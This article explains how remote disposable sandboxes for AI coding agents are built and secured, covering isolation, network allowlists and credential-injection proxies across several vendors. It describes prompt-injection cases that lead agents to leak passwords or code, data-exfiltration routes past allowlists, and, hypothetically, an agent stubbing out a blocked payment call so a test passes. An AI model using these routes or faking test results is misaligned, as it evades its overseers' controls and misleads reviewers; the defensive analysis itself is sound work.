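# Remote disposable sandboxes for AI agents

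## What moves when an agent runs on a remote machine

A remote disposable sandbox is a computer that a company creates for a single AI agent task and destroys afterwards. It is usually a virtual machine or a container in a data centre, and the agent uses it to run commands, edit files and test code. Most agents that work this way write software. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Mistral's Vibe Code Web and Cognition's Devin all offer some version of this. The developer describes a task in a browser or a terminal and later gets back a proposed code change.

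An agent has several parts, though, and they need not all sit on the same machine.

### The parts of a coding agent

An agent's model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test by itself, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent harness" for the software around the model (tools, memory, permission limits, feedback) that enables it to carry out long tasks. The core of a harness is a loop, and "agent harness" and "agent loop" are often used interchangeably. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the model evaluates the request, calls tools, receives their results and repeats until the task is complete. For example, the model might produce a request to run the payment tests. The agent loop runs that command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model,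 which picks the next step.

A tool is any action the model can take through the loop, such as running a shell command, editing a file or calling an outside service. Many of these services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting tools to models. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing this surrounding software without changing the model.

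The sandbox is the isolated machine or container where commands run and files change. The session log is an append-only record that, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, holds every model call, tool call and result, so an engineer can reconstruct a whole run from it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the loop summarises older messages or drops them from the model's input, while a complete log keeps the originals.

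The main division in OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* is between a control plane and an execution plane. The control plane handles model calls, approvals, tracing and recovery. The execution plane is the sandbox, where the model's commands read files and run programs. In a hosted product, the control plane also includes the services that create and destroy sandboxes. The sandbox is trusted less than the control plane because it runs whatever the model writes, so OpenAI advises developers to keep billing, audit logs and human review in the control plane.

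Four current arrangements show how differently the parts can fall:

| Arrangement | Agent loop | Commands and files | Session log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal | Laptop | Laptop | Laptop |
| Claude Code cloud session | Anthropic's virtual machine | The same virtual machine | Anthropic's servers |
| OpenAI Agents API, hosted sandbox | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's sandbox | OpenAI's servers |
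| OpenAI Agents API, self-hosted sandbox | OpenAI's servers | A machine the customer chooses | OpenAI's servers |

The last two rows belong to a service that OpenAI launched in September 2026 with *Introducing the Agents API* (2026). They reflect a wider shift, since spring 2026, towards running the loop outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, the customer's machine in the last row can be a laptop, so a loop in a data centre can run commands on it. Claude Code's Remote Control feature can look like a cloud session from a phone, but the session stays on the developer's own computer and uses that computer's files and network.

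The model runs on its provider's servers in all four. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox. So even when a developer runs the agent locally, the code it reads leaves their machine.

### A laptop and a fresh machine

Unless something restricts it, an agent on a developer's laptop runs commands under the developer's user account. Those commands can read the developer's files, including private keys, use logins saved by command-line tools, and connect to anything reachable from the office network. Local sandboxing narrows this access, though sometimes less than people expect. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands and the processes they start, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session) still run directly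 on the host.

Each cloud session on Anthropic's own infrastructure gets a fresh Ubuntu virtual machine with roughly 4 processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. The machine comes with the common programming languages and a clone of the repository from GitHub, so it normally lacks any commits the developer hasn't pushed. It also lacks anything the developer installed or configured only on the laptop.

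If the repository has no GitHub copy that Claude can use, Claude Code uploads the local copy instead, including uncommitted edits to files that Git already tracks. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted edits to files whose names suggest passwords or keys. Anthropic warns that on native Windows, Claude Code uploads those edits too.

Traffic in the other direction is simpler. In Mistral's *Sandbox environment* the rule is that the sandbox cannot reach the developer's machine at all.

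### Reasons for moving, and the price

Of the reasons to run an agent remotely, containment has the most security arguments behind it, and many of them concern prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so someone who plants an instruction in a web page, a bug report or a package's documentation can get an agent that reads it to obey, for instance by collecting passwords and sending them to an outside address. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection, code theft and malware among the risks of giving Codex internet access. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* advises developers to design agents on the assumption that prompt injection will be attempted.

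Moving an agent to a remote machine limits the loss from a successful prompt injection, but the limit depends on what the machine contains. An injection on a laptop can reach the developer's files and logins, while one on a disposable machine can reach one repository and whatever else somebody put there, which can still be a lot. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which the agent loop, the credentials and the model's generated code shared one container. An attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to obtain the access tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Any sandbox with a network connection can also leak whatever the agent can read.

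Running agents remotely also has practical advantages. Two agents editing the same folder on a laptop interfere with each other unless the developer maintains separate working copies, whereas each task in an Anthropic cloud session gets its own machine and branch. The session also keeps running after the developer closes the laptop. OpenAI's *Codex web* also supports parallel tasks and background work.

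Containment matters more when an agent works unattended, because nobody is there to approve each command. Claude Code's cloud sessions do not offer the manual permission mode. The developer can instead have a classifier review the agent's actions, let the agent edit files freely, or require it to get a plan approved before it edits any files.

But running the agent remotely also means rebuilding the developer's set-up on a new machine. This is usually done with a setup script, which installs dependencies before the agent starts. Common failures listed by Anthropic include network rules that block a package registry, scripts that refer to a file missing from a fresh clone, and commands that worked on the laptop but need a different form on Ubuntu. To avoid repeating the installation, Anthropic saves the disk after a successful setup and reuses it for about seven days, provided the script finishes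 within roughly five minutes. The saved disk keeps installed packages, but a database that the script started will not be running in the next session.

Starting a remote sandbox also takes time. In Anthropic's early single-container design, every session had to clone the repository and boot before the model could produce its first word, even if the session never needed a sandbox. GitHub reports in *Copilot cloud agent starts 20% faster with Actions custom images* (2026) that it improved the agent's start-up by 50% in March 2026 and by a further 20% in April.

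Vendors charge for remote sandboxes in different ways. Anthropic does not charge separately for the virtual machine, but parallel sessions use up the account's shared rate limits proportionately faster. GitHub meters machine minutes and model usage separately, according to its *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. OpenAI bills its hosted sandboxes at container rates, separately from model usage.

Companies that build their own system need substantial engineering time. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) reports that the company spent more than a year on the virtual machines and over nine months on the software that manages them. Cognition sells an alternative to building, so it has an incentive to emphasize the difficulty, though the figures are at least about its own product. Anthropic itself recommends staying on the laptop for work that depends on local tools or configuration.

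### What a sandbox shares with its host

Providers commonly run many customers' sandboxes on one physical server. Agents in a data centre therefore need a boundary between sandboxes, in addition to the one that protects the developer's laptop. The options for separating sandboxes differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls memory, disks and network connections, which programs request through system calls.

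A container is a group of ordinary processes. The host's kernel restricts which files, network resources and other processes they can see. Containers start quickly and use little extra memory. But all containers on a server make their system calls to the same kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container into the host.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between, written as an ordinary program. It intercepts the container's system calls, handles most of them itself and makes only a narrow set of calls to the host's kernel. The two still share that kernel, but much less of it lies open to attack. In exchange, programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and a few do not work.

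A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, running on hardware that the host simulates. Amazon's Firecracker is the best-known system for making them. Code inside a microVM makes system calls to the microVM's kernel and can't call the host's kernel directly. To reach the host, an attacker would have to break the virtualisation layer or the physical hardware beneath it.

Cognition argues that shared kernels are unfit for agents because agents write their own code and run arbitrary commands. It claims that one compromised container session can reach every other container's files and credentials, but this overstates the risk, since the attacker first needs a kernel flaw or a careless configuration to escape the container. Cognition also calls VM-level isolation the industry consensus, though practice doesn't quite look like one. Anthropic gives each cloud session a virtual machine,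 while OpenAI describes Codex's cloud sandboxes as isolated containers, a term that doesn't specify the underlying isolation. The layers can also be combined. In *Sandboxing and AI*, akingscote (2026) prefers gVisor nested inside a monitored container cluster.

None of this affects what an agent does through its allowed connections. An agent with open network access and a password in its files can leak the password from a microVM as easily as from a container.

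### The build machine as ancestor

Disposable machines are older than agents. For decades, software teams have used continuous integration, in which a server builds and tests the code each time a developer submits a change. Hosted versions start with a clean machine, fetch the repository, install its dependencies, run the tests, report the result and discard the machine.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub Actions, the company's continuous-integration service, and users pay for it in Actions minutes. They prepare the machine with a setup-steps file. According to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, they can use the same file to switch to larger machines, Windows or their own machines. Each session can last at most 59 minutes.

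A build job runs a script that somebody wrote in advance, while an agent chooses each command after reading the result of the last one, which may include text from strangers. Cognition also describes agents that open a change, wait hours or days for a reviewer, and then need their half-finished state back. Build machines never had to restore that state, but providers now do it with snapshots, or saved copies of the machine.

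### One task, from request to teardown

Suppose a test of a company's payment code has started to fail. The code is in a private GitHub repository. The test needs a library from the company's private package registry and a test API key, which lets it make simulated charges through a payment provider. A developer asks an agent to fix the test and closes the laptop. This job raises five questions: who defines the boundary around the agent, which services it can reach, where the secrets are stored, what evidence comes back, and what remains afterward.

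The control plane first looks up the environment, which is the saved configuration from which the sandbox will start. Somebody has already answered the first question in that configuration. On Anthropic's service, it may have been the developer or an organisation Owner who shares one environment with every member. On GitHub, it is whoever edits the setup-steps file in the repository. If the company hosts the sandbox itself, its infrastructure team sets the network boundary.

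The new machine then clones the private repository, which requires a credential, and the setup script tries to install the library. Anthropic's default allowlist, the set of hosts a sandbox may contact, includes the major public registries but not this company's private one, so the installation fails until somebody adds that registry's address.

Once the library is installed, the agent runs the test, reads the error, edits the code and runs the test again. Each run has to contact the payment provider. If that is Stripe, Anthropic's default allowlist will block the call because it contains no Stripe address. Codex would block it too, because it turns internet access off by default after setup. A hosted sandbox on OpenAI's newer Agents API would allow it, because outbound access is on by default.

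The two keys are harder to handle than the network. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex makes secrets available to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. The setup script can therefore use the registry key, but the payment key is gone by the time the test needs it. Anthropic's network secrets work for the payment test but not for the registry, because a proxy outside the machine adds the key to each matching request, and the sandbox connects to that proxy only after the setup script has run. The simple fallbacks both expose a key. On Codex, the payment key can go into an ordinary environment variable, where the agent's commands can read it. On Anthropic's service, the registry key can go into the setup script, where anyone who uses the environment can read it.

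Once the test passes, the agent pushes a branch to GitHub. The developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change, and compares the old code with the new. This comparison can't show whether the test ever contacted the payment provider. If the provider was blocked, the agent might have replaced the call with a stand-in that always succeeds, and the test would still pass. A careful reviewer will therefore want to see the command output too. Anthropic's cloud sessions add a link to the session in commits and pull requests so that the reviewer can open the run.

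The remote machine is temporary. Mistral deletes the sandbox when the session ends. Anthropic pauses an idle machine after a few minutes and may reclaim it later. If it does, reopening the session restores the conversation on a new machine, but not the commands that were still running. OpenAI may delete a hosted sandbox after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals, though finished files in a designated output folder remain available for download. The branch on GitHub remains in every case, but if a colleague asks for a correction three days later, the agent may have to clone the repository and install the library again.

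## Network access, from offline containers in 2025 to allowlists in 2026

In the payment example, the network settings alone could determine whether the test ran. When OpenAI launched the first version of Codex's cloud agent in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked, and developers had no setting to turn it on. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent could use only the code in the connected GitHub repositories and whatever a setup script had already installed. Most services now offer an allowlist, which lets an agent install packages and call test services but also creates a route for sending out stolen data.

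### Codex's two phases

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the original design a "two-phase runtime model". In the first phase, Codex starts a container, checks out the repository and runs the developer's setup script, which has full internet access and can read the environment's secrets. In the second phase, Codex removes the secrets, cuts off network access and starts the agent, which edits files and runs tests using what the script left on disk. OpenAI runs the script and the agent in separate shell sessions, so the agent doesn't get variables the script sets with `export` unless the script also writes them to a start-up file.

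The separation works because a setup script does the same thing whatever a bug report contains. The agent might follow hostile instructions in the report, but by then it has no stored secrets to reveal and no connection to send anything over. The setup phase is weaker because package managers often run code that comes with the packages they install, and a malicious package would run while both the network and the secrets were available.

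The design also stopped a lot of ordinary work. In the forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, an agent tried to install a project's packages with pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, and got a connection error from the public registry. Without the packages, it couldn't run the project's tests. Another developer had the same problem with Bun, a rival tool, and wrote that none of their JavaScript or TypeScript repositories had worked so far. The usual workaround was to install everything in the setup script, which at least one developer in the thread hadn't known about. This helped some of them, but another got pnpm to finish only by skipping the scripts that packages run after installation.

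Private dependencies caused more trouble. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, developers whose Go projects used private packages found that their secrets worked in the environment's test terminal but were missing during real tasks. Go fetches missing packages when it builds a program, but fetching a private one requires a password and a network connection, and neither was available in the second phase.

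People post on support forums when something breaks, so these threads don't show how often Codex failed. But the pnpm thread includes a failure that the code change alone wouldn't reveal. The agent reported that the installation had not finished and that it would try running the tests anyway.

### Choosing hosts and methods

On June 3, 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI let users turn on internet access for the agent phase. It stayed off by default, and in company workspaces an administrator decides whether to allow it. A developer who turns it on can start with an empty allowlist, a preset list of common software sources, or access to every domain.

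Codex can also limit the agent to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which request information, and block methods such as POST, which normally send it. OpenAI illustrates the risk with a GitHub issue that asks the agent to run a script, which then sends the latest commit to an outside server in a POST request. The preset list and the method limit would each block that request, because the server isn't on the list and POST isn't allowed.

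In *Codex agent internet access*, the software developer Willison (2025) counted 71 domains in the preset and noted that any of them might let data out, so he thought the limit on HTTP methods was wise. The limit helps, but a GET request can carry data in its URL, so it protects only while the attacker can't see what the permitted server receives. It also blocks legitimate work, because Git normally uses POST to download over HTTPS, as does any program that creates a charge at a payment provider.

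The option was unreliable at first. In *Codex missing internet access controls*, users reported in late June 2025 that the switch had vanished, and one found that older environments had also lost access. In *Codex internet access not working*, a developer had turned access on, added the preset list and allowed all methods. Setup worked, but every request from the agent phase in the same environment failed with a "network unreachable" error. One possible cause is that Codex sends outbound traffic through a proxy, a relay that passes on permitted requests, and the developer's version of Node.js ignores proxy settings by default in its built-in web client. In that case, the requests failed because they bypassed the proxy, not because the allowlist was wrong.

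According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a small site's guide from October, Codex now inspects a project, works out which packages and services it needs, and tests the setup before the developer publishes it for later tasks. That should remove some of the guesswork behind the 2025 complaints. Network access has also expanded. Seventeen months earlier, the product could not open a public web page. Tailscale, whose software joins machines into a private network, reports that Codex Cloud can now use it to connect to a team's own tools.

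### Claude Code's access levels

Anthropic's cloud sessions start with a list of permitted hosts already in place. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* set out four levels:

| Level | Outbound connections |
|---|---|
| None | None through the session's network |
| Trusted (default) | Hosts on Anthropic's default list |
| Custom | Hosts the developer lists, plus the default list if wanted |
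| Full | Any domain |

Anthropic has since merged Trusted and Custom into a single level, Limited, with a checkbox for the default list. New environments start with the box ticked, so they behave as Trusted did. An old Custom list containing a bare asterisk, which already allowed full access, now opens as Full.

Unlike Codex's switch, these levels also apply to the setup script. At None the script can't download packages, so a project with outside dependencies needs a more open level for the whole session. Installing at Limited and then changing the environment to None doesn't help later sessions, because changing the allowed hosts makes Anthropic rerun the setup script. A developer could close the network after a session starts, since running sessions pick up a changed setting within about a minute, but someone would have to be there at the right moment to do it, even though the agent is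 meant to work unattended.

### What the default list lets through

The July 2026 version of the default list had about 200 entries. Most were package registries, container registries, code hosts and sources of Linux updates, which a build would need. The list also included monitoring services such as Datadog and Honeycomb, which exist to receive data from their customers.

The broadest entries are wildcards, in which an asterisk stands for any subdomain. The list includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, and Anthropic has since added `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`. These cover storage services where anyone with an account can rent space. A company might need the Amazon entry to let its agent download test data from the company's own storage bucket (a named container for files). The same entry also lets the agent upload the company's code to a bucket where a stranger controls who can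 read it.

Cursor sells a code editor with cloud agents, which upload screenshots and videos to one Amazon bucket. In *Security & Network*, Cursor asks customers with an allowlist to add that bucket's exact address. It advises against a wildcard for all Amazon storage in the region, because an agent controlled by a prompt injection could then send data to any bucket there. Anthropic's default entry is much broader than that wildcard, since it also covers Amazon's other regions and many Amazon services besides storage.

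There is a case for the broad default, because cloud platforms spread their services over many host names, and software that uses them breaks in confusing ways when one is missing. Still, "Trusted" was a poor name for a list that includes storage anyone can rent. The companies that run these servers may well deserve trust, but that doesn't extend to all their customers. A domain name identifies the server's operator, but often not the account that receives the data.

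How much this matters depends on the host. A company's private package registry has one operator and one owner, so its name describes well where data goes. Amazon usually puts the bucket's name in the host name, so an exact allowlist entry can select a single bucket. On `storage.googleapis.com`, the bucket's name can be in the URL path instead, so an entry for that host permits every bucket Google's customers have created.

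A filter that checked paths as well as hosts could tell those buckets apart, but HTTPS encrypts each request's path and method, leaving only the host name visible in transit. To enforce rules on either, the filter has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, which some software rejects. Even a request to the right path can reach the wrong person's account if the service chooses the account based on the key in the request.

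### Traffic outside the allowlist

Some of a Claude Code session's traffic doesn't go through the list at all, and stays open even at None.

One such route leads to GitHub through a separate proxy, which handles all GitHub operations and supplies the credentials from outside the virtual machine. The proxy serves GitHub API requests only for the repositories attached to the session. In July 2026 it also limited pushes to the session's current branch. Anthropic now documents a looser rule. The proxy still refuses to delete branches or push tags, but a push can update any branch unless the repository's own protection rules prevent it. Anything the agent pushes to a public repository is public too.

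An agent can also reach outside services through connectors, which are MCP services that a developer enables for a session, such as an issue tracker or a chat system. Anthropic's servers make the connection, so the service's host doesn't need to be on the allowlist. An agent with no network access of its own could therefore still post a file to a chat channel if the connector allows posting. Anthropic advises turning off any connector the task doesn't need. On OpenAI's Agents API, some MCP tools likewise connect from OpenAI's service, while others connect from the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*. A firewall around the sandbox controls only the latter.

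Storing a key for a host as a network secret in an environment also lets sessions there contact that host, whatever the access level, with a few exceptions. A reviewer who checks only the list of allowed domains will miss hosts reachable this way.

The last route connects the agent loop, which runs inside the virtual machine, to the model. Anthropic warns that even with network access disabled, this connection "may allow data to exit the VM", but doesn't explain how. Anthropic receives whatever the agent reads in any case, but `api.anthropic.com` also serves all of its other customers, so here too the host name doesn't determine which account receives the data. As long as the loop runs inside the sandbox, closing this connection stops the agent.

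Ordinary web traffic from a session also passes through a security proxy meant to stop malicious requests and abuse. In July, Anthropic described this proxy as filtering content and recording every host name requested. The current description mentions neither, though Anthropic may only have shortened the page. A team that wants a record of where its agents connected can't be sure that the proxy keeps one.

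A permitted service can also connect sandboxes to one another. OpenAI meant the agents in a July 2026 security evaluation to be fully isolated from each other, but their sandboxes could all reach the same internal package repository. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation for the evaluator METR.

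### GitHub's firewall and Docker's policy

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent also starts with a default allowlist, which covers package registries, container registries, certificate authorities and the hosts from which a testing tool downloads web browsers. Since July 2025, repository settings have included options to add hosts, remove the default list for a stricter setup, or turn off the firewall (*Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent*, 2025). In April 2026, GitHub extended these controls to whole organisations (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026).

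Copilot's rules can be more specific than Anthropic's. An entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, but an entry for a full web address permits only that path and the paths under it. A company could allow access to one project's folder on its package server and block the rest. When a request is blocked, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. In the payment example, a reviewer would learn from that warning that the test never contacted the provider.

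The firewall covers less of the machine, though, because it applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or processes started by the setup steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it shouldn't be considered "a comprehensive security solution".

Docker, the company behind the most widely used container software, takes an approach closer to a traditional firewall. In Docker's *Manage cloud network policy*, a rule consists of a destination, such as `api.github.com:443` (443 is the HTTPS port). An account's policy can start by allowing everything, by denying everything, or from a "balanced" preset that allows only common development services. If a destination matches both an allow rule and a deny rule, the deny rule wins, so a customer can allow a broad wildcard and still block one dangerous host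 under it. This helps less with rented storage, where the customer doesn't yet know which hosts to block.

Docker's cloud rules can't restrict methods or paths, but they come with a log of connection decisions. Docker recommends attempting a connection from inside the sandbox and then checking the log, which is good advice for any of these products. Rules for an individual local sandbox don't carry over to the cloud. Resetting the account policy replaces its network rules with one that allows every host, though a cautious user might expect it to block them all.

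The main differences, with Codex as OpenAI documented it in spring 2026:

| Service | Starting point | Most exact rule | Outside the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Off once setup ends | Domain, plus a limit on methods | Setup script |
| Claude Code cloud session | Anthropic's default list | Host name | GitHub proxy, connectors, hosts with a network secret, model API |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's default list | Web address and path | Setup steps, MCP servers, GitHub's own hosts |
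| Cursor cloud agent | Any host | Domain | Cursor's services, code hosts |
| Docker cloud sandbox | The account's policy | Host and port | No exceptions documented |

Cursor's default network access is the most permissive. Its cloud agents run every terminal command without asking, and Cursor acknowledges that a prompt injection could lead one to upload code to a malicious site. OpenAI's Agents API is also open by default, so the industry hasn't settled on a cautious default. Codex's offline phase remains the strictest of the five, and many developers posted that they couldn't run their tests under it.

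### The hosts in the payment example

Suppose the payment code is written in Python, the private registry is at `packages.example.com` and the payment provider is Stripe. The job then needs these hosts:

| Host | Purpose | What else an entry for the host allows |
|---|---|---|
| `github.com` | Clone the repository, push the branch | Any repository on GitHub that the agent has a credential for, and all public ones |
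| `pypi.org`, `files.pythonhosted.org` | Install public packages | Any public Python package, including a malicious one |
| `packages.example.com` | Install the company's library | Everything on the registry that the credential permits, perhaps including uploads |
| `api.stripe.com` | Make simulated charges | Requests to any Stripe account for which the agent has a key |
| The model provider's API | Run the agent | Requests to any account on that API for which the agent has a key |

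Few of these need to be on the agent's allowlist. In the two-phase version of Codex, the setup script installs both kinds of package before the restrictions begin, and Codex fetches the repository. The agent phase needs only one entry, `api.stripe.com`, with POST allowed. The method setting applies to the whole environment, so it would also allow POST requests to any other domain on the list, which is a good reason to leave the 71-domain preset off.

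Copilot also needs only one allowlist entry if the setup steps install the packages. That entry can be narrower than Codex's, because a rule with a path can allow access to only the part of Stripe's service that the test uses.

On Claude Code, the safest choice is Limited with the default list unticked and three hosts added, two for public Python packages and one for the private registry. GitHub traffic has its own proxy. Stripe needs no entry if the team stores the test key as a network secret, which opens the host automatically. Compared with the default, this setup removes about 200 entries that the job never uses, including all of the rented storage. However, the next new dependency may fail until somebody adds its host.

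Docker's network rules have no separate setup phase, so the packages, the repository and Stripe all need to be reachable from the start. The developer should list them when creating the sandbox, because Docker rejects later changes to a single sandbox's rules. In an example from Docker, a sandbox for Claude Code explicitly allows only `github.com:443`. The agent's own configuration presumably allows the connection to the model, since Docker lets that configuration list the hosts the agent needs.

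If `packages.example.com` exists only inside the company's network, none of these cloud machines can reach it through an allowlist entry alone. The company can either set up a private connection, such as one through Tailscale, or run the sandbox inside its own network.

Stripe uses the same host for test mode and live mode, and the key in each request determines whether the charge is simulated or real. If someone puts a live key in the environment by mistake, every network rule described here will let the charge through.

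## How keys moved out of the sandbox, October 2025 to November 2026

Network rules control where a request can go, but the key inside the request often determines what the receiving service will do. The payment test can't run without a Stripe key, and the easiest place to put one is an environment variable, a named value that each program passes on to the programs it starts.

That inheritance exposes the key. When the agent runs the tests, the test runner and any program it starts get a copy of every variable, and every library loaded into those programs can read them. The command `printenv` lists them all. Putting the key in a file is hardly safer, because the agent's commands usually run under the same account as the test that has to open the file. The *Overview* from E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, has the same warning about keys built into a sandbox's template.

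A key can leak this way without any prompt injection. A malicious package can read the variable while the model does exactly what the developer asked. A failing test can print its settings, including the key, and the agent loop then copies that output into the conversation and sends it to the model provider. Colleagues can see the key too, since anyone who uses a Claude Code cloud environment can read its variables. Anthropic does keep the variables that configure Claude Code's own telemetry away from the agent's commands, but only because no command needs them. The payment key can't be withheld in the same way because the test needs it.

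### Four places for a key

| Arrangement | Example | What hostile code in the sandbox can do |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the sandbox | Environment variable in a Claude Code cloud session | Copy the key and use it from anywhere |
| Key present only during setup | Secrets in Codex's cloud environments | Copy the key, but only if the code runs during setup |
| Key bundled with a resource | Git access in Claude Managed Agents | Use the resource, and copy the key if it is readable |
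| Key held outside and injected | Claude Code's network secrets | Use the key through a proxy while the sandbox runs |

Codex removes secrets after setup. This works for the registry key but not for the payment key, which the agent needs on every test run.

Bundling attaches a key to one resource in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic described an example from Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. While the sandbox starts, the service uses a repository's access token to clone the code, then builds the token into the Git remote, the saved address that Git uses to push and pull, so the agent can run `git push` without handling the token. Anthropic presents this as a way to keep tokens out of reach of generated code, but that depends on how the token is stored, which Anthropic doesn't explain. In an ordinary Git installation, a token in a remote's address is stored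 as plain text in the repository's configuration file, where any command can read it.

Credential injection avoids that uncertainty by keeping the key on another machine, or at least outside the sandbox's virtual machine. The sandbox sends a request without the real key, and a proxy adds the key before forwarding the request.

### Claude Code's GitHub proxy

Anthropic used this approach for GitHub when it launched Claude Code on the web in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the company designed the sandbox so that Git credentials and signing keys would never be inside it. A push worked as follows:

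1. The virtual machine received a scoped credential made for Anthropic's proxy. The developer's GitHub token stayed on Anthropic's servers.
2. When the agent ran `git push`, Git sent the commits to the proxy along with the scoped credential.
3. The proxy verified the credential and inspected the push, including whether it targeted the branch configured for the session.
4. If the push passed, the proxy attached the real GitHub token and forwarded the request to GitHub.

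GitHub's access tokens can be limited to certain repositories, but not to one branch. In the third step, the proxy not only hid the key but could also read Git operations, so it could enforce a limit to one branch.

Anthropic dropped the branch limit, so the agent fixing the payment test could push to the main branch if the repository has no protection rules of its own. If the company deploys every change to that branch, the agent's code could reach customers before anyone reviews it.

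For requests to GitHub's API, which covers issues and pull requests, the `GITHUB_TOKEN` variable holds the placeholder `proxy-injected`, and the proxy substitutes the real credential when the request leaves. A script that needs the actual token won't work. A developer can set a real token in the environment's variables instead, but Anthropic passes it into the virtual machine unchanged, which puts a key back inside the sandbox.

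The proxy also blocks GitHub's GraphQL interface, so common commands such as `gh pr` and `gh issue` fail. Anthropic doesn't say why, but one likely reason is that all GraphQL queries go to the same address, so a proxy that enforces limits by repository would have to interpret each query.

All this protected only GitHub credentials. In July 2026, nine months after the launch, Anthropic still told users that "no dedicated secrets store exists yet" and that they shouldn't put API keys in an environment. If a session needed a key, Anthropic advised users to add it knowing that others could read it. By November 22, the product had network secrets, which apply the same method to most other web services.

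### One simulated charge through a proxy

Suppose the payment test makes a simulated charge by sending a POST request to `https://api.stripe.com/v1/charges`. Stripe reads the key from the `Authorization` header, one of the labelled lines sent with a web request.

The test first needs a value to use as a key, because Stripe's library won't send a request without one. On OpenAI's Agents API, the environment variable holds a placeholder. With Claude Code's network secrets, the developer may have to set a dummy value, because the feature doesn't put anything in the sandbox's environment variables or files.

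The test then opens an encrypted connection to `api.stripe.com`. The proxy can't read or change the encrypted headers, so it has to intercept the connection. A server normally proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority that the client already trusts, so the sandbox has to trust an additional authority that the proxy controls. The proxy signs its own certificate for `api.stripe.com`, the test accepts it, and the encrypted connection ends at the proxy instead of at Stripe.

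Anyone with that authority's private key could impersonate any website to the sandbox. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, the company creates a separate, temporary authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key in a process outside the sandbox. A stolen key for one customer's sandbox therefore can't be used to intercept another customer's traffic. Interception still causes some failures, for example when a program uses its own list of trusted authorities and rejects the proxy's certificate.

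With the request decrypted, the proxy compares its destination with the hosts listed for each key. `api.stripe.com` matches, so the proxy rewrites the header:

```
From the test:  Authorization: Bearer placeholder
To Stripe:      Authorization: Bearer sk_test_...
```

The proxy then opens its own encrypted connection to Stripe, forwards the request and passes the reply back to the test. Stripe receives an ordinary request with a valid key.

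Replacing the header can also stop an agent from sending data to a permitted service with an attacker's key, which an allowlist can't do. The firewall at Vercel, a web-hosting company, overwrites any header of the same name that the sandbox sends, which would replace the attacker's key with the company's. This fails if the service also accepts keys elsewhere, such as in the web address. A proxy that only replaces a placeholder may let the attacker's key through.

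When a key isn't injected, the resulting error can be misleading. In E2B's own example, the secret is a Stripe key. If someone misspells the secret's name, the sandbox still starts, but the proxy removes the header and forwards the charge request without a key. Stripe rejects the request, and the developer sees an authentication error that looks like the result of a bad key. An agent told to make the test pass might then rewrite working payment code.

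### The spread during 2026

In ten months, credential injection went from a special arrangement for GitHub to a common feature of agent sandboxes.

| Service | Injection available | What the sandbox holds | Where the proxy can send the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel Sandbox | February 2026 | No key | Exact or wildcard domains |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | April 2026 | No key | Hosts the customer's code covers |
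| Claude Managed Agents | By mid-June 2026 | Placeholder | Domains the customer lists |
| Docker cloud sandboxes | By December 2026 | Placeholder | Exact hosts, for custom secrets |
| E2B | By September 2026, in private beta | No key | Hosts named in a rule |
| OpenAI Agents API | By October 2026 | Placeholder | Exact hosts |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Between late July and November 22, 2026 | No key | Exact or wildcard hosts |

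In May 2026, Docker's *Credentials* described a proxy for sandboxes on the developer's own computer. According to its *Release notes* (2026), Docker introduced cloud sandboxes on August 26 and, on September 1, added an option to save credentials when launching one. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents*, from December, describes a separate secret store for cloud sandboxes started from the command line. Keys saved for local sandboxes don't carry over to it.

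Several services keep keys in a vault, which stores secrets but won't display them again. In April, Managed Agents already used one for the tokens that authorise MCP tools. The agent calls a tool through a proxy, which fetches the token and contacts the outside service, so even the agent loop never holds the token. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced the extension of vaults to environment variables, which lets command-line tools from companies such as Notion and Sentry work in the sandbox with a placeholder instead of the real key.

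OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the public beta of the Agents API to September 10. The API's vaults hold both kinds of credential. A developer has to list a host twice, once so that the sandbox can connect to it and again so that the proxy can send it the secret. This separation is sensible because a sandbox may need to contact many hosts that should never receive the payment key.

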